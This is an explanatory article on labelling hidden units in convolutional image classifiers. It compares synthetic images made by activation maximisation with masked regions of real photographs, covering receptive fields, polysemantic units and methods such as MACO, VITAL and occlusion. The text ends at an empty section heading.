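# Synthetic images and masked real-image regions as evidence for labelling hidden units in convolutional networks

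## What is a hidden unit, and why does it need a label?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into an answer, such as the name of the object in it, through a series of layers. Each layer computes patterns from the output of the layer before it. Researchers call the middle layers hidden because they are neither the image nor the answer. These layers contain hundreds or thousands of small pattern detectors, called hidden units. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit should detect, so someone has to work out afterwards what it responds to.

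The usual way to label a hidden unit is to look at pictures that excite it. These can be synthetic images, which a computer generates to excite the unit, or real photographs masked to show only the regions that excite it. A person or a program can use either kind to come up with a short phrase, which is the unit's label. The two kinds of picture look very different and can be misleading in different ways.

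### Filters, layers and activation maps

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 all down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The network lays the filter over one corner of a greyscale image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath, and adds up the nine products. The sum is 0 over a patch of even brightness, and 3 over a patch that is black (0) in its left and middle columns and white (1) in its right column. The network then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. Most networks also set negative sums to zero, so this filter gives a positive number for edges that go from dark to light, left to right, and zero for edges that go the other way. The resulting grid of numbers, one for each position, is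 the filter's activation map, which shows where in the image the pattern occurs and how strongly.

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. A filter in the next layer runs over all the channels at once, with separate weights for each, so it can respond to combinations such as a curve above a pair of dark spots.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a unit is one channel, meaning one learned filter with a response at every position of the image. Many papers call this a "neuron", but *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" for the filter's response at a single position and "channel" for the filter's responses at all positions. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, has 512 units with maps of 14 by 14 positions, so one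 photograph produces about 100,000 responses in that layer alone.

Units in later layers can respond to larger things because they have larger receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its response at one position. If every filter is three-by-three, a first-layer unit's receptive field is three pixels wide. A second-layer unit depends on a three-by-three block of first-layer responses, so its receptive field is five pixels wide, and a third-layer unit's is seven. Receptive fields grow faster when the network also shrinks its maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which is called pooling.

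Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule for calculating the width of a receptive field. Each layer contributes its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it (the stride is how far a filter moves at each step), and the width is the sum of these contributions plus one. A three-wide filter, two-wide pooling with a stride of 2, and another three-wide filter give 2 + 1 + (2 × 2) + 1 = 8 pixels, compared with 5 for the two filters alone. At the final map, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide for AlexNet, an early classifier, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for the deeper ResNet-50. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so every position in ResNet-50's final map can in principle depend on the entire picture.

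In practice, a hidden unit depends mostly on the middle of its receptive field, because more paths through the network lead to it from the central pixels. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre in a bell curve, and that the pixels with a real effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

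Units at different depths also respond to different features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier whose early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and whose later layers contain detectors for floppy ears and wheels.

To rank photographs by how much they excite a unit, a researcher has to reduce each activation map to one number. The common choices are the map's maximum and its mean, which can produce different rankings. Suppose a small dog's face in the corner of a photograph produces a response of 40 at four positions on a 14-by-14 map and zero elsewhere. The maximum is 40 and the mean is about 0.8. A second photograph with a weak response of 2 at every position has a maximum and a mean of 2, so it ranks below the first photograph by maximum but above it by mean.

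Bau and colleagues tested unit 150 of a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars. The training labels did not include airplanes, but the unit responded to airplanes anyway. The researchers took the unit's maximum response to each image and counted the image as an airplane if that maximum exceeded 23.4. This method told airplanes from other objects in a separate photo collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

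### Two ways to look at one unit

Imagine a unit late in some classifier that responds to the faces of dogs, and suppose that nobody knows this yet.

One researcher uses activation maximisation, in which a program starts from random noise and changes the image step by step so that the unit responds more and more strongly. The resulting image might show several wet noses, eyes in places where no animal has them, and snouts that merge into one another, with fur filling the gaps. The anatomy is impossible, but most people would still see a resemblance to a dog.

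Another researcher runs fifty thousand photographs through the network, keeps the nine that activate the unit most, and blacks out each one except where the activation map is high. Each photograph then shows a single patch, such as a beagle's face, a poodle's face, or the muzzle of a terrier leaning out of a car window, with the car blacked out.

Olah and colleagues describe a real unit much like this one, which detects dog heads whichever way they face. They found its synthetic image informative despite the impossible geometry, and the photographs that excited the unit most supported what the image suggested. In their view, the synthetic image shows what causes the unit to respond, because everything in it is there to raise the response. The photographs show how the unit behaves on ordinary input and whether a second kind of thing also excites it. They think these two kinds of evidence together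 already make a strong case for a label, but they base this judgement on long experience with such units and did not measure it.

### What a label asserts

Someone who labels the imagined unit "dog faces" predicts at least that a new photograph of a dog's face will excite it. Most people will also take the label to mean that little else will. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a good description should cover both which inputs produce a high response and which do not.

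In their example, a unit responds to pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" fits both dogs but leaves out the cat. "Animal" fits all three pictures that excite the unit, but also the three that don't. Only "pet" fits the first three and excludes the rest. The error in "animal" is harder to notice than the error in "dog", because a person who looks only at the pictures with the strongest responses will find an animal in every one.

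A subtler mistake is to name an object in the label when the unit responds to a property of that object. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe an example in GoogLeNet, the classifier that other papers call InceptionV1. The synthetic image for one unit had a pair of eyes and edges that curved downward, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then synthesised several images at once and required them to differ from each other. Some had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upward. Fur texture now seemed a better description, and real photographs broadly supported it. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

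### Units with more than one meaning

Some units do not correspond to a single idea such as "fur", and they are the main problem for any method that labels each unit with one phrase. GoogLeNet, for example, contains a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A unit that responds to varied images is not polysemantic if one phrase covers them all. The dog-head detector responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which look quite different as pixels, but "dog head" describes both.

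Some hidden units respond to more than one concept, such as cats and cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes the concepts in such a unit as ones that appear unrelated from a human perspective, and allows that networks may represent things for which people have no words. So perhaps a cat's face and a car's front share some property that nobody has named. Olah and colleagues reject this for the cat-and-car unit because its synthetic images contain recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a blend of them.

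In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether one hidden property can explain a unit's responses to different classes of image. One unit near the end of a ResNet-50 responds to images of digital clocks and of cauliflowers. They measured how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed to its response, first for clock images and then for cauliflower images. If one property explained both responses, the two patterns of contribution should be similar. Their similarity was 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, just under the 0.5 cut-off below which the researchers call a unit polysemantic. They got stronger evidence by splitting the unit in two, dividing its incoming connections according to which class they served. On new images, one half responded to clocks about as strongly as the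 original unit had and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other half did the reverse. The responses would not separate this cleanly if both depended on a single shared property.

It is less certain why training produces such units. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more patterns to represent than units stores several patterns in one unit. Olah and colleagues traced an example in GoogLeNet, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over units that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually separate the two signals.

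Someone with a one-phrase label has no such help. The synthetic image of a polysemantic unit may show only one of its meanings, or several jumbled together and hard to read. Labels based on photographs can also miss a meaning. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that writes labels from masked photographs. For a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, the program left out the cupcakes. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic units as a major obstacle to understanding what networks learn. It splits units much as Hesse and colleagues did, but mainly in a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

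### What labels are for

Labels for a network's units let a researcher explain its answers in terms of its parts. Bau and colleagues found that the four units that mattered most when their scene classifier recognised ski resorts were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they switched off those four units, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Researchers can also use labels to audit a network. Hernandez and colleagues took networks trained on photographs with all faces blurred for privacy, and searched their program's labels for words such as "face" and "nose". They still found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks of the same designs trained on unblurred photographs.

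The same researchers used labels to repair a network. They trained a small classifier, ResNet18, on 1,000 images of each of ten kinds of object. On half of the images they wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner, which gave the network an easy clue unrelated to the object itself. When they tested it on images where the written word was random and usually wrong, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without text.

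Their program labelled 1,024 units, and about 300 of the labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". To decide which of these units to delete, the researchers removed each one individually and measured how much accuracy dropped on ordinary validation images. They then deleted units in order, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the images with misleading text had risen by 4.9 points, a little under half of the drop the text had caused.

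When the researchers ran the same procedure on all units regardless of label, accuracy rose by less than one point. The labels were therefore informative as a group, though some of the 13 may be wrong. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose to delete 13 units by watching accuracy on the test images. If they had used validation images to decide when to stop, they would have deleted 8 units and gained 3.1 points. Later work on vision transformers addresses the same weakness by changing larger parts than single units. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that adjusting the pathways that carry written text cut the success rate of large misleading words from 39.1% to 2.8%.

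Hernandez and colleagues based their labels entirely on real photographs, 15 for each unit, with the exciting regions marked. We can't tell from the experiment whether synthetic images of those units would also have led to the word "text". To compare the two kinds of evidence, we need to know whether they suggest the same label for the same unit, and which better helps a person predict how the unit will respond to an image they haven't seen. We also need to know which is more likely to mislead people, since either can suggest a wrong label.

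## How is an image synthesised to show what a unit prefers?

When a program trains a network, it holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. In activation maximisation, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It looks for the image x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's response to the image x. R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, such as the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

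The program starts with random noise and runs it through the network. It then works back through the layers to find how much the unit's response would rise or fall if each colour value in each pixel increased slightly. These numbers make up the gradient. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, corrects for the penalty, and repeats. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps each.

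Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They chose it over collecting the existing images that most excite a unit, because someone would then have to decide how many images to keep and work out what they had in common. They also saw no need to restrict the search to existing images.

### What the program maximises

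A convolutional unit produces a map of responses, so the researcher must choose what a(x) measures. The neuron objective is the response at a single position, so the pattern appears once, inside that position's receptive field. The channel objective combines the responses at all positions, and most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from it. Each copy of the pattern raises the total, so the image tends to fill up with copies. A unit whose image is full of eyes may therefore also respond to a single eye.

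The class objective is the network's output for a class, such as "candle". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the raw score for the class, not the probability that the network calculates from all the scores, because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise that probability. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from raw scores, but suggests that the probability may just be harder to optimise.

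Raw scores have a drawback too, because an image that raises one unit's score may also raise another's. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image synthesised for the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Similarly, an image synthesised for a hidden unit shows something that excites it, but other units in the layer may respond even more strongly, so the image may not show what distinguishes that unit.

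Researchers often test these methods on class outputs because, unlike with hidden units, they know in advance what the image should show.

### A unit with an exact answer

For the simplest kind of unit, a formula gives the image that produces the largest response. Suppose an image has three pixels, on a scale where mid-grey is 0 and negative numbers are darker, and a unit has weights 1, 0 and −1. The unit's response is the first pixel minus the third. Making the first pixel brighter and the third darker would raise the response without limit, so we require the image to have length 1, meaning that the squares of its three numbers add up to 1.

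The starting image is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives a response of 0.6. The gradient equals the weights, (1, 0, −1), because brightening the first pixel raises the response, brightening the third lowers it, and brightening the second has no effect. Adding the gradient gives (1.6, 0.8, −1), and dividing by this image's length, about 2.05, gives (0.78, 0.39, −0.49). The response is now 1.27. A second step gives (0.76, 0.17, −0.63) and a response of 1.39. The second pixel fades towards grey, and the image approaches the unit's weights scaled to length 1, (0.71, 0, −0.71), where the response is 1.41.

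Erhan and colleagues used the same procedure, but after every step they rescaled the image's pixel values so that its norm matched the average for their dataset. For a first-layer unit, the result is a copy of the filter, which researchers can view directly, so the method is useful only in deeper layers.

Deeper units have no such formula, because their gradient changes as the image changes. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the responses of two first-layer units, which have weights (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) and set negative sums to zero. The second-layer unit responds equally to an edge in either direction. The program climbs from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.71, 0, −0.71), as before, but from (0, 0.8, 0.6) to (−0.71, 0, 0.71). Both answers are correct, but each run finds only one. In a real network, some peaks are also lower than others, and the program can get stuck on a low one.

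Erhan and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the starting point seemed to matter. They trained small, non-convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starting points, and most runs produced roughly the same pattern. When they moved to 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer converged on a single pattern.

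### Why unrestricted images look like noise

Without a penalty, the method produces images that excite the unit strongly but look like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show one that CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, classifies as a bell pepper, though no person would recognise it as one. Most of the pattern is high-frequency, meaning it changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

Nobody fully understands why this happens. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. Working backwards through such layers gives some pixels a larger gradient than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern.

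In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively suggest another reason why fine detail changes fastest during synthesis. Photographs contain much more coarse variation than fine detail, so first-layer filters for coarse edges respond more strongly on average. They measured an average response of 90 for the five coarsest edge filters and 5.4 for the five finest. The next layer may need large weights on the fine filters to use their weak signals. Those weights would then amplify the gradient for fine detail on its way back to the pixels.

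The unit does respond to the static, so the static is not a mistake in the calculation. It is related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that static appears less often in networks that resist such changes. But a person can't label a unit from static, so researchers restrict the search in various ways.

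### Penalties and blurring

Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, which limits extreme colours. Other researchers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. Yosinski and colleagues alternated between a step along the gradient and a clean-up step, which could shrink all the pixel values slightly, blur the image, or blank out pixels that were faint or contributed little to the response.

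These measures work better in combination, but someone has to choose the strength of each. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and kept four after looking at the results. Choosing by eye favours settings that produce recognisable pictures, which are not necessarily the settings that represent the unit best.

Penalties on fine detail remove useful sharp edges as well as noise, because both involve abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers replaced ordinary blurring with a filter that smooths flat areas and preserves edges, but *Feature Visualization* describes this as only a slight improvement.

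### Random shifts and rotations

In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google introduced a way to reduce noise without penalising fine detail directly. Before each step, the program moves the image slightly at random and calculates the gradient for the moved version. Noise tends to excite a unit only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's filters, so a small shift spoils the effect, but an eye still excites an eye detector after the same shift. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

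Random changes weaken the response, because the image has to work fairly well in many positions instead of as well as possible in one. Fel and colleagues found that the average score for the class outputs of a vision transformer was 12.4 without random changes and 3.2 with them. Deeper networks also need more kinds of change, and larger ones.

### Waves instead of pixels

Another remedy is for the program to adjust the image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. The Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light and dark to ripples a couple of pixels wide. The program scales its adjustments so that the fine waves change more slowly than the broad ones.

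Two neighbouring pixels can illustrate the effect. Suppose that the gradient is (1, −0.6), so the response rises if the first pixel becomes brighter and the second darker. An ordinary step changes the pixels by (1, −0.6), which creates a sharp contrast. If the pixels are instead written as c + 0.1f and c − 0.1f, where c is their shared brightness and f is a contrast that counts for only a tenth as much, the gradient is 0.4 for c and 0.16 for f. A step of the same size now changes the pixels by about (0.42, 0.38). The response still rises, but both pixels brighten by nearly the same amount, which is a coarse change instead of a fine one.

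*Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. It treats colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Every image is still possible and the peaks stay where they were, but the program takes a different route and may reach a different peak. The article reports that the images looked much better and developed faster, especially when combined with random shifts. It leaves open whether the new description only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural images.

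Researchers still use this method. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network, with 2,048 steps and rotations of up to 15 degrees.

### Images drawn by a second network

A stronger restriction is to generate the picture with another network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture resembling a photograph. The program adjusts the code rather than the pixels, so it can reach only pictures that the generator can produce, most of which have natural colours and coherent shapes.

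The image can be misleading because the generator may add things that aren't needed to activate the unit. If a unit responds to whiskers, for example, the generator might draw a whole cat, because whiskers and cats appear together in its training photographs.

The researchers tested for this problem by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They used the same generator to synthesise images for the output units. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked natural. The generator therefore does not make everything look like a normal photograph. But the alterations affected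 whole pictures, so the test doesn't show whether a particular detail, such as the cat around the whiskers, comes from the unit or from the generator.

The method has other weaknesses. The generator was trained on CaffeNet's codes, and image quality fell for networks with different designs, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it excited a unit.

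More recent methods use diffusion models, the type of network behind many AI image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion draw an image that excites the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that the prompt is a bottleneck because information about the unit has to pass through words. This is a particular problem for units whose preferred pattern has no common name.

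### MACO

Fel and colleagues wanted a method that would work on deep networks without a generator. They found that with the Fourier recipe, fine waves eventually appear in the images synthesised for such networks, however many random changes the program makes. The images they synthesised on a vision transformer, ten for each of 1,000 classes, had much more energy in the fine waves than real photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

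The MACO method treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. Phases largely determine the shapes in a picture. An edge, for instance, appears where many waves line up. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and changes only the phases. The image therefore has a natural balance of coarse and fine patterns at every step, and the objective needs no penalty. The program takes 256 steps, each time adding a little noise and using a random crop that is on average a quarter of the image.

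Other networks could also classify the class images made this way from ResNetV2, a convolutional network. VGG-16 assigned 90% of them to the intended class, compared with 20% for images from the Fourier recipe. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports much weaker results for MACO on ResNet-50, which assigned only 29% of the images synthesised from it to the intended class. The two teams used different networks and settings, so MACO's results may depend heavily on these choices.

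In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six hidden features that contributed most to a network's answer for each photograph, then used MACO to synthesise one image to excite all six. ResNet-50 gave this image the same class as the photograph in 92% of cases, so the image preserved much of what the network had used. For a standard vision transformer, the classes matched in 11% of cases.

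A drawback of fixing the magnitudes is that MACO has to give every image the same amount of fine detail, even though a clear sky has almost none and a wire mesh has a lot. MACO partly compensates by making the areas that mattered least during the optimisation transparent. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes need to depart from the natural balance, for example to reveal that a network relies on a misleading clue.

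### VITAL

Görgün and colleagues replaced maximisation with a method called VITAL. It cuts photographs into patches and collects those that activate the hidden unit most. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the image produces the same distribution of response values in earlier layers as the patches do.

Suppose one channel's responses at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the synthetic image, and 2, 9 and 4 in a patch. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 9, 2 and 4. The error is the average squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6, and the program changes the image to reduce it. Only the values have to match, not their positions, so the result need not copy the patch. The image is also less likely to fill with repeated eyes or snouts, because that would produce more high values than the patches contain.

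Patches for a beak detector may also contain grass, which plain matching would reproduce. VITAL therefore weights each response by an estimate of how much it contributed to the response of the unit under study.

In tests on class outputs, ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, identified 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. Synthesising an image for a hidden unit takes two to three minutes.

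VITAL's images depend on the photographs, which is a drawback for labelling. If the top patches leave out something that excites a unit, the synthetic image will probably leave it out too. A match between the two is therefore weaker evidence for a label than a match between photographs and an image optimised from noise using only the unit's response.

### Several different images for one unit

Repeating the synthesis from different noise often doesn't show what else excites a unit, because the runs tend to end in similar images. *Feature Visualization* produced its varied images for the fur detector with an objective that included a diversity term, which rewards differences between images synthesised together.

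To compare images, the program needs a summary of each one that ignores where things are. For every pair of channels i and j in a layer, it multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (response of i × response of j)

The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together and how strongly. The program compares the tables of every pair of images using cosine similarity, which here is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have no non-zero entries in common. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities, so maximising it makes the images less alike by this measure.

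For example, suppose a layer has a curve channel and a fur channel. One image produces a curve response of 2 at the left of the map, and another produces the same response at the right. Both tables contain a 4 for curve with curve and zeros elsewhere, so their similarity is 1, and moving the curve does not raise the objective. If the second image contains fur instead of a curve, the only non-zero entry in its table is for fur with fur, so the similarity falls to 0 and the objective rises.

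The term that pushes the images to differ can also add unrelated features, such as stray eyes, so a feature that appears in only one image may be there just to make that image different. There is no rule for how different the images should be.

Other researchers sort training photographs into clusters and start each run from the average of one cluster. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, search for a batch of images that all excite a unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. They aim to find out which changes to an image leave the unit's response intact.

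### One scale from static to photographs

*Feature Visualization* places all these approaches on one scale, according to how strongly they restrict the image. The scale runs from unrestricted images, through frequency penalties, random shifts and rotations, and learned generators, to real photographs from a dataset. Picking out top-activating images is also a search for the highest response, but only among images that already exist. VITAL came later, but its reliance on real patches would put it near the photographs.

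A weakly restricted image contains little that doesn't excite the unit, but it may look unlike the images the network normally processes. Stronger restriction makes the image look more natural, but may also introduce things that merely accompany what excites the unit, such as the grass around a bird.

In their survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a single rule for updating the image. Each step combines a change that raises the unit's response, a change that makes the image more realistic, and a little random noise for variety. If the realism part has no weight, the resulting image looks like television static.

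Zhou and colleagues describe the scale in terms of probability. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x) the response to it. They propose to draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(βs(x))

where β sets how much the response counts. Suppose that pictures of cars are 100 times as common as pictures of beagles, and that a unit's response is 1 to cars and 5 to beagles. At β = 0 the method draws 100 cars for every beagle. At β = 1 it draws about two cars for every beagle, and at β = 2 about 30 beagles for every car.

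They contrast this with a search that keeps every photograph whose response exceeds a threshold. Strong responses are rare, so most of the photographs it keeps produce responses just above the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change much of the set. They tested their method on a vision transformer, but their argument about thresholds is mathematical and also applies to convolutional networks.

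## How are the regions of real images chosen and masked?

The other kind of evidence comes from real photographs. A program ranks the photographs in a dataset by how strongly the unit responds to them, keeps the top few, and hides or darkens everything in each one except the region that caused the response.

Studies differ in how many photographs they keep for each unit. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed the top nine. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) searched about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of scenes and half of objects, and showed people the top 60. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) showed people 15, and Hernandez and colleagues also used 15. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still selects top images, in this case for features of a model that handles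 both pictures and text. It then finds the patches with the highest responses and uses another model to name what they share.

Finding the region of a photograph that causes a unit's response is harder than ranking the photographs. A researcher can look at where the unit's activation map is high, or cover parts of the photograph and see how the response changes.

### Thresholding the activation map

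Turning an activation map into a mask requires a cut-off. *Network Dissection* sets each unit's cut-off at the value that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, across every position in every image of the dataset. In their later study of the VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau and colleagues used the top 1%, as did Hernandez and colleagues.

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 images and the unit's map has 14 by 14 positions. That makes 1.96 million responses, of which the top 1% is 19,600, or an average of just under two per image. Most images will have no position above the cut-off, and the top-activating images may have dozens.

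This kind of cut-off works for units whose responses are on different scales because it selects the same share of the dataset's total area for every unit. But that share does not depend on how common the detected feature is. If sky fills a fifth of the area, a 1% cut-off can show only a small part of the sky, even for a perfect sky detector. If buttons fill a thousandth, the same cut-off also admits weaker responses to whatever surrounds them.

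*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same method, uses a different cut-off when it explains the network's output for a single image. It keeps the top fifth of that image's own activation map, which always leaves something visible, even when the unit barely responds to the image.

The map is much coarser than the photograph, so the program also has to enlarge it. *Network Dissection* enlarges the map before applying the cut-off. It places each response at the centre of its receptive field and fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, so the values change steadily between responses. *Net2Vec* (2018) applies the cut-off first and then enlarges the result.

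### An example with sixteen responses

Take the photograph of a terrier leaning out of a car window, and suppose that it is 224 pixels wide and that the unit's activation map has only 4 by 4 positions. Each position then corresponds to a square 56 pixels wide. These are the responses:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
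| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If 0.5% of the unit's responses across the dataset exceed 7, the cut-off is 7 and only the 9 and the 8 are kept. A program that applies the cut-off before enlarging the map leaves two squares visible, one above the other. The squares show the dog's muzzle and together cover a region 56 pixels wide and 112 pixels tall, an eighth of the photograph.

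A program that interpolates before applying the cut-off produces a smaller, rounder region. Between the 9 and the 2 to its right, the values fall by 7 over 56 pixels, so they reach the cut-off after 16 pixels. Between the 9 and the 6 to its left, they fall by only 3 and reach the cut-off after 37 pixels. The visible region is about 53 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall.

Lowering the cut-off to 4 and applying it before enlarging the map also keeps the 6 and the 5. The visible region grows to 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the photograph, and shows the whole face. A cut-off of 1.5 keeps seven squares, which cover 44% of the photograph, and the window frame becomes visible.

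One photograph could suggest labelling a unit "dog muzzle", "dog face" or "dog in a car". Looking at fifteen photographs helps, because most of them probably won't contain a car. It doesn't help if they all have the same surroundings, such as grass around cows.

### Covering parts of the image

A unit's response at one position can depend on pixels well outside the corresponding square, so a thresholded mask may leave out some of those pixels. To find out which pixels matter, a researcher can use occlusion, which means covering part of the photograph and running it through the network again.

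For each of several photographs, Zeiler and Fergus chose the unit in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly, then slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the unit's total response. In a photograph of a dog, the response fell when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the chosen unit responded to some text on the car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. Labelling a unit therefore requires measuring the unit's own response, because the network's answer may depend on different pixels.

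Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used occlusion to measure how large a unit's receptive field is in practice. They covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch of a photograph with random values, moved the patch three pixels at a time, and made a separate copy for each position. A 224-pixel photograph allows 72 positions in each direction, or about 5,000 copies. They ran all the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's response changed. This gave a map for each photograph, with high values where covering the image had changed the response a lot.

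They then shifted each map so that the location of the unit's strongest response was at the centre, and averaged the maps over the unit's top images. The average is the unit's empirical receptive field. They did this for two networks with the same design, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. The table gives the average widths in pixels, from an early layer to the last pooling layer:

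| Layer | Theoretical width | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In pool1, the empirical receptive field is nearly as wide as the theoretical one. In pool5 of the scene network, it is 37% as wide as the theoretical field and covers about 14% of its area.

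Luo and colleagues explain mathematically why the share shrinks with depth. A pixel influences a deep unit through many chains of connections, and each chain can shift slightly to one side at every layer. These shifts partly cancel out, like the steps of a random walk. The spread of a unit's influential pixels therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. With six layers of three-wide filters whose weights are all equal, the theoretical field is 13 pixels wide and the standard deviation of the influence is 2 pixels. With 24 such layers, the field is 49 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 4.

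The measured widths follow the same pattern, although the calculation assumes a much simpler network than the ones in the table, and Luo and colleagues also found that the influential area grows during training.

Occlusion with a small patch may underestimate the size of a unit's receptive field. If one visible dog's eye is enough to activate a unit, covering either eye will barely change the response, and an 11-pixel patch will rarely cover both. A larger patch can cover both, but locates the important pixels less precisely.

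Even these smaller fields are larger than the squares of the activation map. The pool5 map has 6 by 6 positions, so each covers a square about 37 pixels wide on a 224-pixel photograph, while a typical empirical field is 72 pixels wide. A mask that shows only one map square leaves out roughly three-quarters of the area that affects the response. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues therefore used the empirical fields together with the activation maps to cut out the regions they asked crowd workers to name.

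### Random masks

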